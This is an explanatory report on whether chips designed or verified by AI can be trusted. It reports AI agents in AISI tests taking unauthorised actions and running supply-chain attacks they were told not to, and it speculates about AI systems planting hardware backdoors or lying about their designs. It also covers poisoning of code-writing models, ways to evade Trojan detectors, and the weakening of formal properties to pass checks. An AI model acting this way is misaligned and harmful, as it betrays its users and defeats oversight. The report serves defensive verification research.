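The attack has two triggers, which are easy to confuse. A word in the prompt makes the model write a flawed design, and a particular input then activates the flaw in the finished circuit. In five case studies, the model's flawed designs included:

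- a memory that returned a fixed wrong value when a program read one particular address
- a queue that failed to store one particular byte
- an arbiter, which shares a resource between several users, that favoured one user for a certain combination of requests
- an adder that gave correct answers but used a slower arrangement of gates

The researchers scored poisoned models on VerilogEval, a standard test of AI-written hardware code. In two of the case studies, the poisoned model scored 95% and 97% as high as the clean one, too small a difference to reveal the poisoning. The test's prompts rarely contain unusual words, so they would seldom trigger a flawed design.

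A company would also test the design itself, which would catch most of these flaws. The queue fails on one byte value in 256, so about 1,200 random writes would have a 99% chance of including that value. The slow adder would pass any check of its answers, but a search for the fastest circuit would reject it. Mankali and colleagues did not run their designs through the later stages of verification, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would need much rarer triggers. Their experiments show that poisoned data can control what a model writes, but not that the resulting backdoor would still be in the design at tape-out.

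It is also uncertain whether the attack would work on the much larger models that companies now use for chip design. Poisoning even a small share of a very large training set would mean planting many examples. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests data poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

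Removing comments from the training code would take away one hiding place for trigger words, but it made the model 1.62 times less likely to write a correct design. Researchers have since proposed more selective defences. *SafeTune* (2026) screens both the prompts and the RTL in the training data. It assumes that the attacker can add examples but cannot change the training process or the verification tools. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) acts while the model is writing code. *RTLGuard* (2026) proposes a lightweight defence for models that are already poisoned. A company that buys access to a design model may be unable to use *SafeTune*, because it never sees the training data.

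### The AI system itself

An AI system might also add a backdoor without having learned from poisoned examples. Someone could train it to serve a particular company or government and leave it to choose how. Or it could develop an unintended aim during training, such as avoiding human control, and add a backdoor to further that aim. Both possibilities are conjecture for hardware.

Some of what such an attack would require already exists. AI systems write RTL for real projects, and Mankali and colleagues cite several studies in which people used language models to design hardware Trojans. An inference chip would be an unusually convenient target for an AI system because later versions of the same model might run on it. Those versions could supply the trigger in their own output, which passes through the chip, without an outside accomplice, but they would need some way to know what the trigger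 was.

There is less evidence that an AI system would do this without being asked. The closest examples come from software, where AI agents have attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with a component that other people build into their own products. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its security tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, according to an AISI technical paper that Willison quotes, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attack failed, and AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with a real person.

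In September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of its simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra was tested with its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, switched off. AISI cautions that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently.

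These findings make it harder to assume that an AI system will use only the methods its users authorised. But Mythos 5 attempted its attack to solve the security challenge it had been set. An agent asked to make a multiplier faster has no comparable reason to add a backdoor, because a dormant one takes up a little space and does nothing for the agent's score. Adding a hidden function would make sense mainly for an agent with some aim beyond the task, and neither finding establishes that the models had one.

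No publicly documented hardware backdoor appears to have originated with an AI system. This is only weak evidence that such backdoors don't exist, because few chips with AI-written logic have reached customers, and a backdoor that hasn't been triggered would not have attracted attention.

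## Can people or AI tools find a backdoor by reading the design?

Researchers have sometimes found planted backdoors in RTL code and in photographs of finished chips. But they could nearly always compare the suspicious part with something they already understood, and an inspector has much less to compare against when the design is unexplained.

### Searching for logic that almost never matters

A backdoor has to stay inactive until its trigger arrives, so the wires that recognise the trigger almost never affect an output. FANCI, a program that searches chip designs for such wires, gives each pair of connected wires a control value, which measures how strongly wire A controls wire B. It picks perhaps 10,000 random settings of the other signals that affect B and checks whether switching A from 0 to 1 changes B in each one. The control value is the fraction of settings in which B changes, so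 if B changes in 5,000 of them, the value is 0.5.

Suppose a circuit checks for one secret 64-bit pattern. Flipping a single input bit changes the result only if the other 63 bits already match, so the control value is 2^−63, or about 10⁻¹⁹. FANCI's 10,000 samples will almost certainly show no change, so it will flag the wire. A simulation would have to try the secret pattern to reveal this circuit, while FANCI only has to find that the inputs rarely affect the result. FANCI should also flag Thomas Read's formula, which has no rarely active signals, because 62 of the 64 inputs can each change the answer in only two of the 2^64 cases.

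FANCI's developers tested the tool on circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans, and it flagged at least one wire from every backdoor. It wrongly flagged about 8% of the wires in the smallest circuit and under 1% in the others. It also caught all of the stealthy attacks by teams from the United States and Europe that tried to defeat it.

An attacker who knows the method can make the trigger harder to spot by having the circuit check one byte per clock cycle. Each bit then has a control value of 1/128 in its byte's comparison, which is much closer to the values in ordinary logic. FANCI's developers say that in their experience it also catches triggers that arrive in several steps. But an earlier tool, which flagged logic that the tests never used, missed many malicious circuits that other researchers designed to evade it.

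Circuits without backdoors also contain logic that rarely matters, such as overflow handling and error recovery. In a design with 10 million wires, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would leave 10,000 wires for someone to investigate, and some Trojans resemble legitimate logic. The hardware half of HAMLOCK, for instance, only checks for unusually high values, so it could be mistaken for overflow protection.

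AI tools can also look for code that resembles known Trojans. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models trained on RTL to rank lines by how suspicious they are. On its own collection of more than 17,000 designs, covering four families of Trojan, it ranked the real Trojan lines within the top few percent. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), an overview, reports that TrojanLoC also identified the modules containing Trojans with an F1 score of 99%, a measure that combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that are real.

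A score like that depends on how common Trojans are in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 99% of Trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean modules. On a chip with 10,000 modules, one of which contains a Trojan, it would raise about 101 alarms, 100 of them false.

A designer could also rewrite a circuit until the detector no longer recognises it. The same overview describes NetDeTox, an AI system that rearranged circuits and evaded detectors of pirated designs in 90% of cases. Some Trojan detectors use the same kind of neural network as those piracy detectors.

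### Disrupting triggers while the chip runs

Engineers can also guard against a Trojan that nobody has found, by adding small circuits that stop the trigger from reaching it intact. The method depends on the kind of trigger:

- **A timer.** Cutting the power to a block erases its count. If engineers have tested a block for 10 million clock cycles without trouble, they can reset it before it ever runs longer than that. At a billion cycles a second, this means a reset every hundredth of a second. The chip must first save any data it still needs somewhere outside the block.
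- **A secret value.** The chip can scramble a block's inputs so that the attacker cannot predict what the block receives. A memory can store scrambled data, and the chip can unscramble it on the way out. A block that squares a number x can receive x times a random number y instead, and the chip then divides the answer by y².
- **A sequence of inputs.** The chip can change their order or insert dummy inputs between them.

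In a prototype microcontroller, these defences increased the area by less than 8%. They worked for every block except the adder, which the engineers protected by using two copies.

Engineers can protect a block with scrambling and resets without understanding how it works inside, which is an advantage for unexplained designs. But they need to know what the block's inputs mean. For example, they can safely reorder requests to a memory only if they know which requests depend on earlier ones. Someone trustworthy also has to add the protective circuits after everyone else has finished work on the design. Scrambling and resets do nothing against a Trojan that needs no trigger, such as one that constantly leaks a key through its power use.

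Another defence is to monitor a chip for the effects of an attack. In a processor, one unit fetches instructions, a second decodes them and a third executes them. A monitor can compare the number fetched with the number executed and raise an alarm if the decoder has added any. This works if only one of the units is malicious. If the same AI system designed all three, it could make their counts match.

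### Photographing the finished chip

After manufacture, inspectors can compare a chip with the layout that the factory received. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this in 2023 on four chips made with progressively smaller features. They could not add Trojans to chips that already existed, so one team made ten small changes to each chip's design file instead. A second team had to find the 40 differences without knowing where they were. The chips contained 3.4 million cells, the standard building blocks of digital circuits, and the second team examined them as follows:

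1. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the layer that contains the cells.
2. They took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and joined them together.
3. They lined up the pictures with the design file, so that every cell in the pictures had a label.
4. Software compared cells that had the same label. It also looked for electrical contacts in places where the design file showed only filler.

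| Feature size | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. In each of the three they missed, the design file named a different cell from the one on the chip. They also got 517 false alarms, 161 of them from dust or debris. A person could check 517 by eye, but at the false-alarm rate for the smallest features, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 25,000.

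Time is another obstacle. The area photographed on the 28-nanometre chip was slightly under one square millimetre. At the same speed, photographing an 800-square-millimetre data-centre processor would take one microscope more than three years. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* notes that some microscopes are designed specifically for photographing chips, and inspectors could use several at once. However, the newest chips have much smaller features. Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must assume the rest are the same.

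In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures. Their improved method detected every original change and reduced the false alarms on three of the four chips. But they also found that some cells with different functions look the same. The 28-nanometre chip's cell library had five such pairs, mostly a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. They designed, but didn't manufacture, a Trojan that disables a small processor's access controls by swapping a few lookalike cells. Chip designers can prevent such swaps with almost no drawback by avoiding the lookalike cells.

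A malicious factory could also make changes below the wiring. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues altered only the dopants, the impurities that control how each region of silicon conducts electricity. The metal, the transistor gates and the outlines of the active regions stayed the same, so the chip's layout looked correct.

One of their designs weakened a random-number generator based on Intel's so that its 128-bit outputs depended on only 32 random bits. The generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. Another design leaked a secret key by changing the power use of just two gates.

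In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues distinguished the dopants with an electron microscope, though Becker and colleagues had thought changes to the dopants would be extremely difficult to see. Sugawara's team had to photograph the layer where the wiring meets the silicon, which can take 16 times as many pictures as a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect that doing this well across a whole chip would be extremely costly.

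Even a perfect match shows only that the factory built the design it was given. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the design tools. If an AI system put a backdoor in the design file, the chip would contain it too, and the comparison would find no difference.

### Looking for parts without a purpose

To find a backdoor that was in the design from the start, an inspector has to notice something that should not be there. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that answers questions about hardware security and can run simulations and formal verification on a design. The paper demonstrates it on an S-Box, a block in the AES encryption standard that swaps each byte for another according to a fixed table.

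This S-Box contained a Trojan. After receiving three particular bytes in a row, it leaked a secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. Three random bytes would trigger it about once in 17 million tries. The S-Box still substituted every byte correctly, so a test of all 256 possible bytes would have found no errors.

VeriChat first checked the code's syntax and found no errors. It then converted the code into gates and counted seven more flip-flops (one-bit memory elements) than a plain S-Box needs. Next it wrote a simulation that sent the three trigger bytes, and the key came out through the status light. Finally, it wrote a formal property requiring the light to stay off after those bytes. The first two attempts failed for reasons other than the leak, but the third produced a counterexample that proved it.

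This was an easy test. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the same team designed, planted and found the Trojan. Some of the extra flip-flops had names such as "trojan_armed", so a text search would have found them. The simulation and the formal property both used the exact trigger, which VeriChat presumably read in the code, so they confirmed the Trojan rather than discovering it.

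The seven extra flip-flops would have been good evidence even without the revealing names, because engineers know what an S-Box is for and how much memory it needs. But suppose an AI system had designed a faster S-Box in an unfamiliar form, with 200 flip-flops. Designers often add flip-flops to split a long calculation into shorter steps, which allows a faster clock, so inspectors would have no reason to find 207 more suspicious than 200. They can recognise a part without a purpose only if they know what the other parts are for, and nobody knows that in an unexplained design.

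Software can work out what some groups of gates in a chip do. The algorithms in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* covered 68% of the gates in a design with more than 375,000 logic elements and helped an analyst find Trojans. But if the same share applied to all the elements, about 120,000 would remain unidentified. An AI-designed circuit with few familiar structures would probably leave a larger share unidentified.

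An inspector may understand exactly what a block does and still not know whether it is a problem. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI agents to examine part of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator. The block they examined passes requests to configure the chip to other units. In simulation, it accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. It passed 30 of them to working units, and the other was for an unused address.

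That is a security hole only if an untrusted program can send requests to the block without another part of the chip checking its permissions first. Nvidia's engineers presumably know whether they intended such a check, but for an unexplained chip there may be nobody who knows.

### The xz backdoor

Software is usually easier to read than a circuit, but in 2024 a backdoor still got into xz, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Freund, the developer who discovered it, reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that it interfered with SSH, a program for logging in to other computers remotely. It replaced a function that SSH uses to check a user's key, probably to give an attacker access. Freund thought the person who committed the code was probably involved, since they had also discussed supposed fixes for the problems it caused.

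The attacker hid most of the malicious code in two compressed files that looked like test data. A compression tool needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so reviewers would not expect to be able to read them. The script that started unpacking the code was only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository, where reviewers normally look. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that anyone who read the repository would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

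The script also made the backdoor harder to find by installing it only when someone was building a package for certain Linux systems, and the backdoor stayed inactive if it detected some debugging tools. Reviewers of SSH had little reason to look at xz, because SSH does not use it directly. Several Linux distributions had modified SSH to work with another component that used xz.

Freund found the backdoor by accident, after noticing that logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A login attempt that had taken 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. He traced the extra half-second to the xz library, where the backdoor was searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed. By then, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

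Someone could have found the backdoor earlier by comparing the packaged release with the repository, or by noticing that no test in the first affected version used the two files. These checks were possible because people knew how the project's parts were supposed to fit together. A company that adopts AI-written code can apply similar checks by doing its own build from the files its reviewers read and removing any file that nothing uses.

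The delay was a lucky clue, because a more efficient backdoor might have added only a few milliseconds. It also stood out because people knew roughly how long a login should take, and they have no such baseline for a record-breaking kernel. If an AI-written kernel ran 1.8 times as fast as the best human version, engineers would be pleased and might not suspect that it would have run 1.9 times as fast without a hidden function.

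### Would an AI system's own explanation help?

If no engineer can explain a design, the company could ask the AI system that produced it, but the answer might be mistaken. In an example from Saha and colleagues, GPT-4o invented one method for detecting leaks through power use and misdescribed two others. Their own assistant did much better, but about one in eight of its factual claims was still wrong. A malicious system could also lie, for instance by describing the status light in the S-Box as a debugging aid.

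An explanation is therefore useful mainly if people can check it without trusting the system that wrote it. Hasan and colleagues likewise argue that engineers should back up AI-generated security analysis with simulation and formal verification.

The explanation should first cover the whole design. If an AI system gives a purpose for 9,900 of a circuit's 10,000 gates, inspectors know to start with the other 100. Inspectors can then test the stated purposes by removing parts. If a group of flip-flops is supposed to make the clock 10% faster, they can remove the group and see whether the clock slows by about that much. Gupta and colleagues did something similar when they switched on the mechanisms of their cache policy one at a time.

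Removing some parts of a design will seem to have no effect. These parts might belong to a backdoor, but they might also handle a rare overflow. As a compromise, researchers proposed in 2010 that each suspicious circuit be replaced with one that raises an alert when a program needs the original, so that software can do the work instead. This keeps the rare function available, but the software has to run on the same untrusted chip.

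The AI system can also express its claims as formal properties, as VeriChat did, so that a machine can check them. Someone else should decide which properties matter. VeriChat kept rewriting its property until the checker gave a useful result, and a designer could do the same until the checker reported a pass. The final property might be true but too weak to be useful, such as one requiring the status light to stay off while the chip is resetting.

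A more demanding test is to give the explanation, but not the design, to another engineer or a different AI system and ask them to build the circuit from it. An equivalence check can then compare the two versions. If they differ, the explanation is incomplete or wrong. If they match and the new version is just as fast, the company can manufacture it instead and no longer needs to trust the original. This would not rule out leaks through timing or power use.

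The rebuilding test will be hardest to pass for a design that has no short explanation. No engineer would have time to read the full explanation, so software would have to check it.

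## Can a mathematical proof stand in for an explanation?

A proof can take the place of an explanation when the only question is whether a circuit gives the right answers. Once software has proved that an unexplained adder matches an ordinary one on every input, an engineer can rely on its sums without knowing why it is designed that way. However, the proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down.

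### Proving that a strange adder adds

A full adder adds three bits: a and b, which come from the two numbers, and c, the carry from the column to the right. It outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. In a textbook design, the sum is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 if at least two are.

Suppose an AI system produces a circuit with different rules:

- The carry is a copy of a if a and b are equal, and otherwise a copy of c.
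- The sum is 1 if all three inputs are 1, or if at least one input is 1 and the carry is 0.

It may not be obvious that this circuit adds, but it has only eight possible inputs, so an engineer can compare them all.

| a | b | c | Textbook carry and sum | AI circuit's carry and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
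| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An adder for two 64-bit numbers and an incoming carry has 129 input bits, so its truth table would have about 7 × 10³⁸ rows. An equivalence checker can compare two circuits without writing out such a table. It feeds the same inputs to both and adds a wire that becomes 1 if any of their outputs differ. A SAT solver, a program that looks for inputs that make a logical formula true, then searches for inputs that set that wire to 1. If it finds some, the engineer has an example of the fault. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent.

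The checker can often split the problem into parts. If both adders are chains of 64 full adders, it can prove that the carries out of the first column match, use that fact in the second column, and continue through the last column. Each column needs eight rows, so 512 rows replace the whole table. Multipliers are much harder because two designs may add up their partial results in different orders and have few matching signals inside.

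Such checks already have a practical use. The electronics site ALLPCB reports that a 64-bit adder designed by PrefixRL, an AI system, is 25% smaller than a comparable one from a leading design tool, and that Nvidia's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. A plain adder is an ideal reference for checking an adder like PrefixRL's. For other blocks, engineers can write the reference as an ordinary program. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) mentions a tool, FormalRTL, that checks AI-written RTL against a model in the programming language C.

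Circuits with memory need a stronger proof because their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. A bounded proof covers a fixed number of clock cycles, perhaps 100, and would miss a Trojan with a longer timer. An unbounded proof covers any number of cycles. It often works by induction, where the prover shows that the two designs agree at the start and that if they agree in one cycle, they also agree in the next. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) announces that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge have produced unbounded proofs that a processor core from Microsoft matches a formal specification of its instruction set. Instruction sets are unusually well suited to such proofs because programmers already need an exact definition of every instruction.

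### Why an untrusted AI can supply the proof

Checking a proof takes very little skill, even if finding it took a great deal. Here is half of a proof that the two full adders always produce the same carry. Suppose the textbook carry is 1 and the AI circuit's carry is 0.

1. If a and b were both 1, the AI circuit would copy a, and its carry would be 1. So they are not both 1.
2. The textbook carry is 1, so at least two inputs are 1.
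3. By lines 1 and 2, c is 1 and exactly one of a and b is 1.
4. Since a and b differ, the AI circuit copies c, and its carry is 1. This contradicts the assumption.

A proof checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If the rules are sound and the checker applies them correctly, no proof of a false claim will pass, however clever or dishonest its author is. A proof with a billion lines takes longer to check than one with four, but it is no harder to trust.

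Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, used this approach when he directed AI agents to design a small processor. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checked them. Hickey never reviewed a proof. He didn't have to trust the agents, only the kernel, the rules and the statement that the agents had proved.

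Asking the designer for the proof also helps with signature-based backdoors, where an equivalence checker working alone would probably run out of time. A circuit with such a backdoor does not match the plain one, so no valid proof of equivalence exists. A buyer who rejects every design without a proof will reject these backdoored circuits, but also some designs from honest makers who could not find a proof.

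A dishonest prover could still cheat by adding a false axiom, from which anything follows, or by replacing the intended statement with a weaker one. Hickey's audits allow only Lean's three standard axioms, and the agent looking for a proof is not allowed to change the statement. By contrast, the framework in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* uses failed checks to revise the RTL, the specification and the properties together. That can clear up a real ambiguity, but someone independent should approve any change to the specification or the properties, since weakening them is an easy way to pass a check.

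### Google's TPU circuits

Google had to verify an AI-written change to one of its TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips it designs for AI. The change came from AlphaEvolve, an agent that evolves code by scoring suggestions from language models. Google DeepMind's paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the agent rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, removing unnecessary bits. Google integrated the rewrite into an upcoming TPU.

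Google DeepMind required the rewrite to pass "robust verification methods" that confirm the circuit still works correctly, but it does not name the methods. The TPU's designers also validated the change and could explain it, and conventional synthesis software independently found the same saving. The case was therefore a useful trial of the process, but it did not test whether verification is enough when nobody can explain the design.

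Whether a bit is unnecessary may depend on the rest of the chip. Suppose a circuit adds eight numbers. Its wires can carry values up to 1,023, but the other blocks never send more than 255. The total stays below 2,048 and fits in 11 bits, while the full range would need 13. To prove the 11-bit circuit equivalent to the 13-bit one, an engineer must tell the checker to assume the limit of 255. If someone later changes another block so that it sends 300, the total can overflow, even though the proof is still valid under its assumption. Anyone who relies on such a proof needs a second one showing that the rest of the chip stays within the limit.

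Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to optimise its next generation of TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. He does not say how Google verified it. Engineers may also be able to explain a counterintuitive circuit once they have studied it, so his remark does not show that Google has adopted one that nobody can explain.

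### Redwood

Architect Labs gave its AI system a much larger job. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), two people wrote a high-level specification for the Redwood accelerator, and the system generated everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels. After a change to the specification, the system could re-verify the design and load it onto an FPGA in under 48 hours.

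Using an AI system to write the proofs is not a problem in itself, provided that an independent program checked them. The bigger risk is that the properties, the RTL and the tests all contain the same misreading of the specification. A buyer would need to read the list of properties and know which parts of the design they cover. Architect Labs also ran some of its checks in its own formal engine, so the buyer should repeat those with another company's software.

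*FCP* (2026) gives a small example of what AI-written tests can miss. AI agents wrote RTL for four kinds of block, and the designs passed their own tests, some lasting hundreds of thousands of clock cycles. Formal checks against a reference reading of the specifications then proved every requirement for a queue and a bridge, but found faults in two other designs. An arbiter could grant access to a shared resource during a reset. A hub could accept a new command in the cycle when it was still handing over the previous response, which the bridge's rules allowed but the hub's did not.

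Architect Labs reports that every Redwood block reached 95% coverage. Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercised, such as the share of its lines or conditions, not how much has been proved correct. The untested 5% may also belong to a single function. *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (2026) explains that one unused operating mode can leave hundreds of lines and thousands of conditions uncovered. One of its examples is the part of an encryption block that prepares longer keys for decryption. The part of a backdoor that acts after the trigger would normally be uncovered too.

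A high coverage figure can also come from bad tests. A language model that sees only fragments of the RTL may write tests that raise coverage by using the circuit in ways its specification forbids. The same paper calls this "dirty coverage". Formal verification can help with the lines that tests miss by proving that no permitted input can reach them. Without such a proof, an AI agent might dismiss a line as unreachable when real inputs do reach it.

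**The speed claim.** Redwood's advantage over Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, is a projection. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives these figures for a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B:

| Version | Clock speed | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Nano on an FPGA | 250 MHz | 12.1 | Measured |
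| Jetson Orin Nano | 1,020 MHz | 28 | Measured |
| Redwood in an 8-nanometre Samsung process | Not given | 49 | Projected |

Architect Labs also projects that the manufactured chip would use 1.34 watts, against 2.59 for the Jetson, and do 3.4 times as much work per watt. The company calibrated its estimate with measurements from the FPGA (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). If the FPGA's speed rose in proportion to its clock, it would produce about 49 tokens a second at the Jetson's 1,020 MHz. The projection may therefore assume roughly that clock speed, with no delay from memory or anything else.

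Only a manufactured chip can confirm those numbers, even if a proof shows that the RTL is correct. Architect Labs is preparing a chip in a TSMC process, but it used a Samsung process for the projection. Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027, so Redwood may face a faster rival by then.

Architect Labs also had AI agents write the specification for a later processor, Frostbite. The agents began with a 141-page document, which the company deleted after the first RTL because many of its estimates were physically impossible. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the agents then used the company's own specification language, which translates into Lean. The formal checks of Frostbite's 31 hardware blocks run to more than 800,000 lines of Lean, according to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*.

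Writing in a formal language removes the ambiguity of English. But the proofs compare the agents' hardware with the agents' own account of what it should do, because people chose only the programs that Frostbite had to run well and the criteria for judging it. Frostbite's instruction set is also new, so there is no older specification to compare it with. To check the agents' account, someone would have to read the parts of those 800,000 lines that state the requirements.

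### One person's verified processor

Hickey gives a much more exact account of what he verified. He specialises in formal methods and used to teach at Caltech. In five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions, he directed five agents that built a compiler, a simple multitasking system and a processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. The agents wrote all of the RTL. He discloses how he checked each step towards the chip:

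| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| From the specification to generated design files | Proof checked by Lean's kernel |
| From those files to the Verilog code that the design tools read | Equivalence check with a SAT solver |
| From the Verilog to gates | Equivalence check with a SAT solver |
| From gates to a manufactured chip | None yet |

Hickey used Yosys, an open-source chip design program, for the equivalence checks because he found no public tool that could translate arbitrary Verilog code into Lean. Anyone relying on those checks has to trust more software than Lean's small kernel. Some SAT solvers can write out a proof for a small checker to confirm, which would reduce the amount of software that has to be trusted.

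Most of the processor also did not start from a proof. In the design Hickey first submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops came from files that Lean's kernel had checked, and the other 614 came from RTL the agents had written directly. An equivalence check can show that the gates match this RTL, but not that the RTL is correct. Hickey later submitted a larger revision and has not repeated the full count for it.

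A proof checker cannot catch some of the kinds of mistakes he recorded. While the agents worked on the mathematics, their error log reached number 256. It included overly broad claims, outdated citations and traps in how a theorem was stated. No incorrect proof entered the record, because the kernel would have rejected it.

People still have to check the statements, which can be as hard to read as code. Hickey has the agents restate each one in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the restatement. The restatement can therefore be weaker than what they proved, but not stronger. Both versions will omit any requirement that nobody thought of.

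Hickey argues that AI has reversed the economics of formal verification, which engineers have long reserved for small, critical blocks because of its cost. His project makes this plausible, but the evidence is limited. He is one expert reporting on his own work, and his design covers less than a quarter of a square millimetre. He also withdrew an estimate of the cost of verification the day he made it, after a second run changed the result by a factor of 52. He expects to receive the finished chip in May 2027.

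### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof doesn't check requirements that are missing from the specification. Suppose the specification for a memory requires every read to return the last value written to that address. A design could meet this requirement and still let one customer read another's prompts, because the specification doesn't mention customers. Hasan and colleagues, who examined access control in Nvidia's accelerator, list reliable ground truth for such security checks as an open problem.

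Having two AI agents separately turn the specification into formal properties can expose some mistakes. In the hardware tests in *FCP*, all 45 disagreements between two agents about a requirement were real errors. Both agents could still miss the same requirement, especially if the specification leaves it out.

A circuit that checks an eight-byte password can compare all eight bytes before it answers, or it can run faster by stopping at the first wrong byte. Both versions give the same answer to every guess, so an equivalence check that compares only answers would pass the faster one. But an attacker who times the faster version can tell how many bytes at the start are right, and can find the password one byte at a time. That takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, instead of up to 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Engineers can't avoid the problem by requiring the faster version to match the slower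 one's timing, since it would then be no faster.

Engineers can rule out some leaks with an information-flow proof. They give two copies of the circuit the same public inputs but different secrets, and a solver looks for any difference that an outsider could see but should not. For the password circuit, it would look for two passwords that both differ from the guess but produce different response times. It would find many such pairs for the faster circuit and none for the plain one. On an inference chip, a similar proof could show that one customer's prompts never affect the content or timing of another's answers. Power use is harder to cover because the RTL does not describe it, so engineers need a physical model or measurements.

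Kernels usually work with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the reference version, so an exact equivalence check would reject many legitimate ones.

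A proof can instead show that the two results always stay within a certain tolerance, but the tolerance leaves room to hide information. A malicious kernel could put one stolen bit in the last digit of each output, and a million outputs would carry 125 kilobytes. A single floating-point multiplication has only one correct rounded answer under the usual standard, so engineers can check a multiplier exactly. OpenAI can also prove some of the data conversions in Jalapeño's kernels correct, because those conversions move numbers without rounding them.

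The unexplained wireless chips have no comparable proof. A digital circuit uses zeros and ones, but a radio signal can take any value, so a proof would have to start from a model of the physics. That model is only approximate, and the designers still have to measure the chip.

**The manufactured chip.** A proof about RTL treats every gate as ideal. An adder proved correct will still give wrong sums if the clock is too fast for the carry to travel through all 64 columns. A factory could also build a chip that differs from the design. The dopant-level Trojan weakened a random-number generator without changing its visible layout, and a proof about the original gates would have remained valid. Proving the logic is still worthwhile. *UCAgent* (2026), a study of AI-driven verification, notes that logic errors are the leading cause of costly redesigns after manufacture.

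### Can the tools be trusted?

A proof checker is a program, and it runs only after a compiler has translated its source code into machine code. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could contain a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code. The attack depends on the fact that programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one:

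1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the working compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source.

Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will now find nothing wrong, but the working compiler still adds the password to every login program it compiles and passes the backdoor on to every later version of itself. A corrupted compiler could also make a proof checker accept one false theorem. Corrupted synthesis software could add a Trojan to correct RTL, though an equivalence check would expose it if the checker itself were sound.

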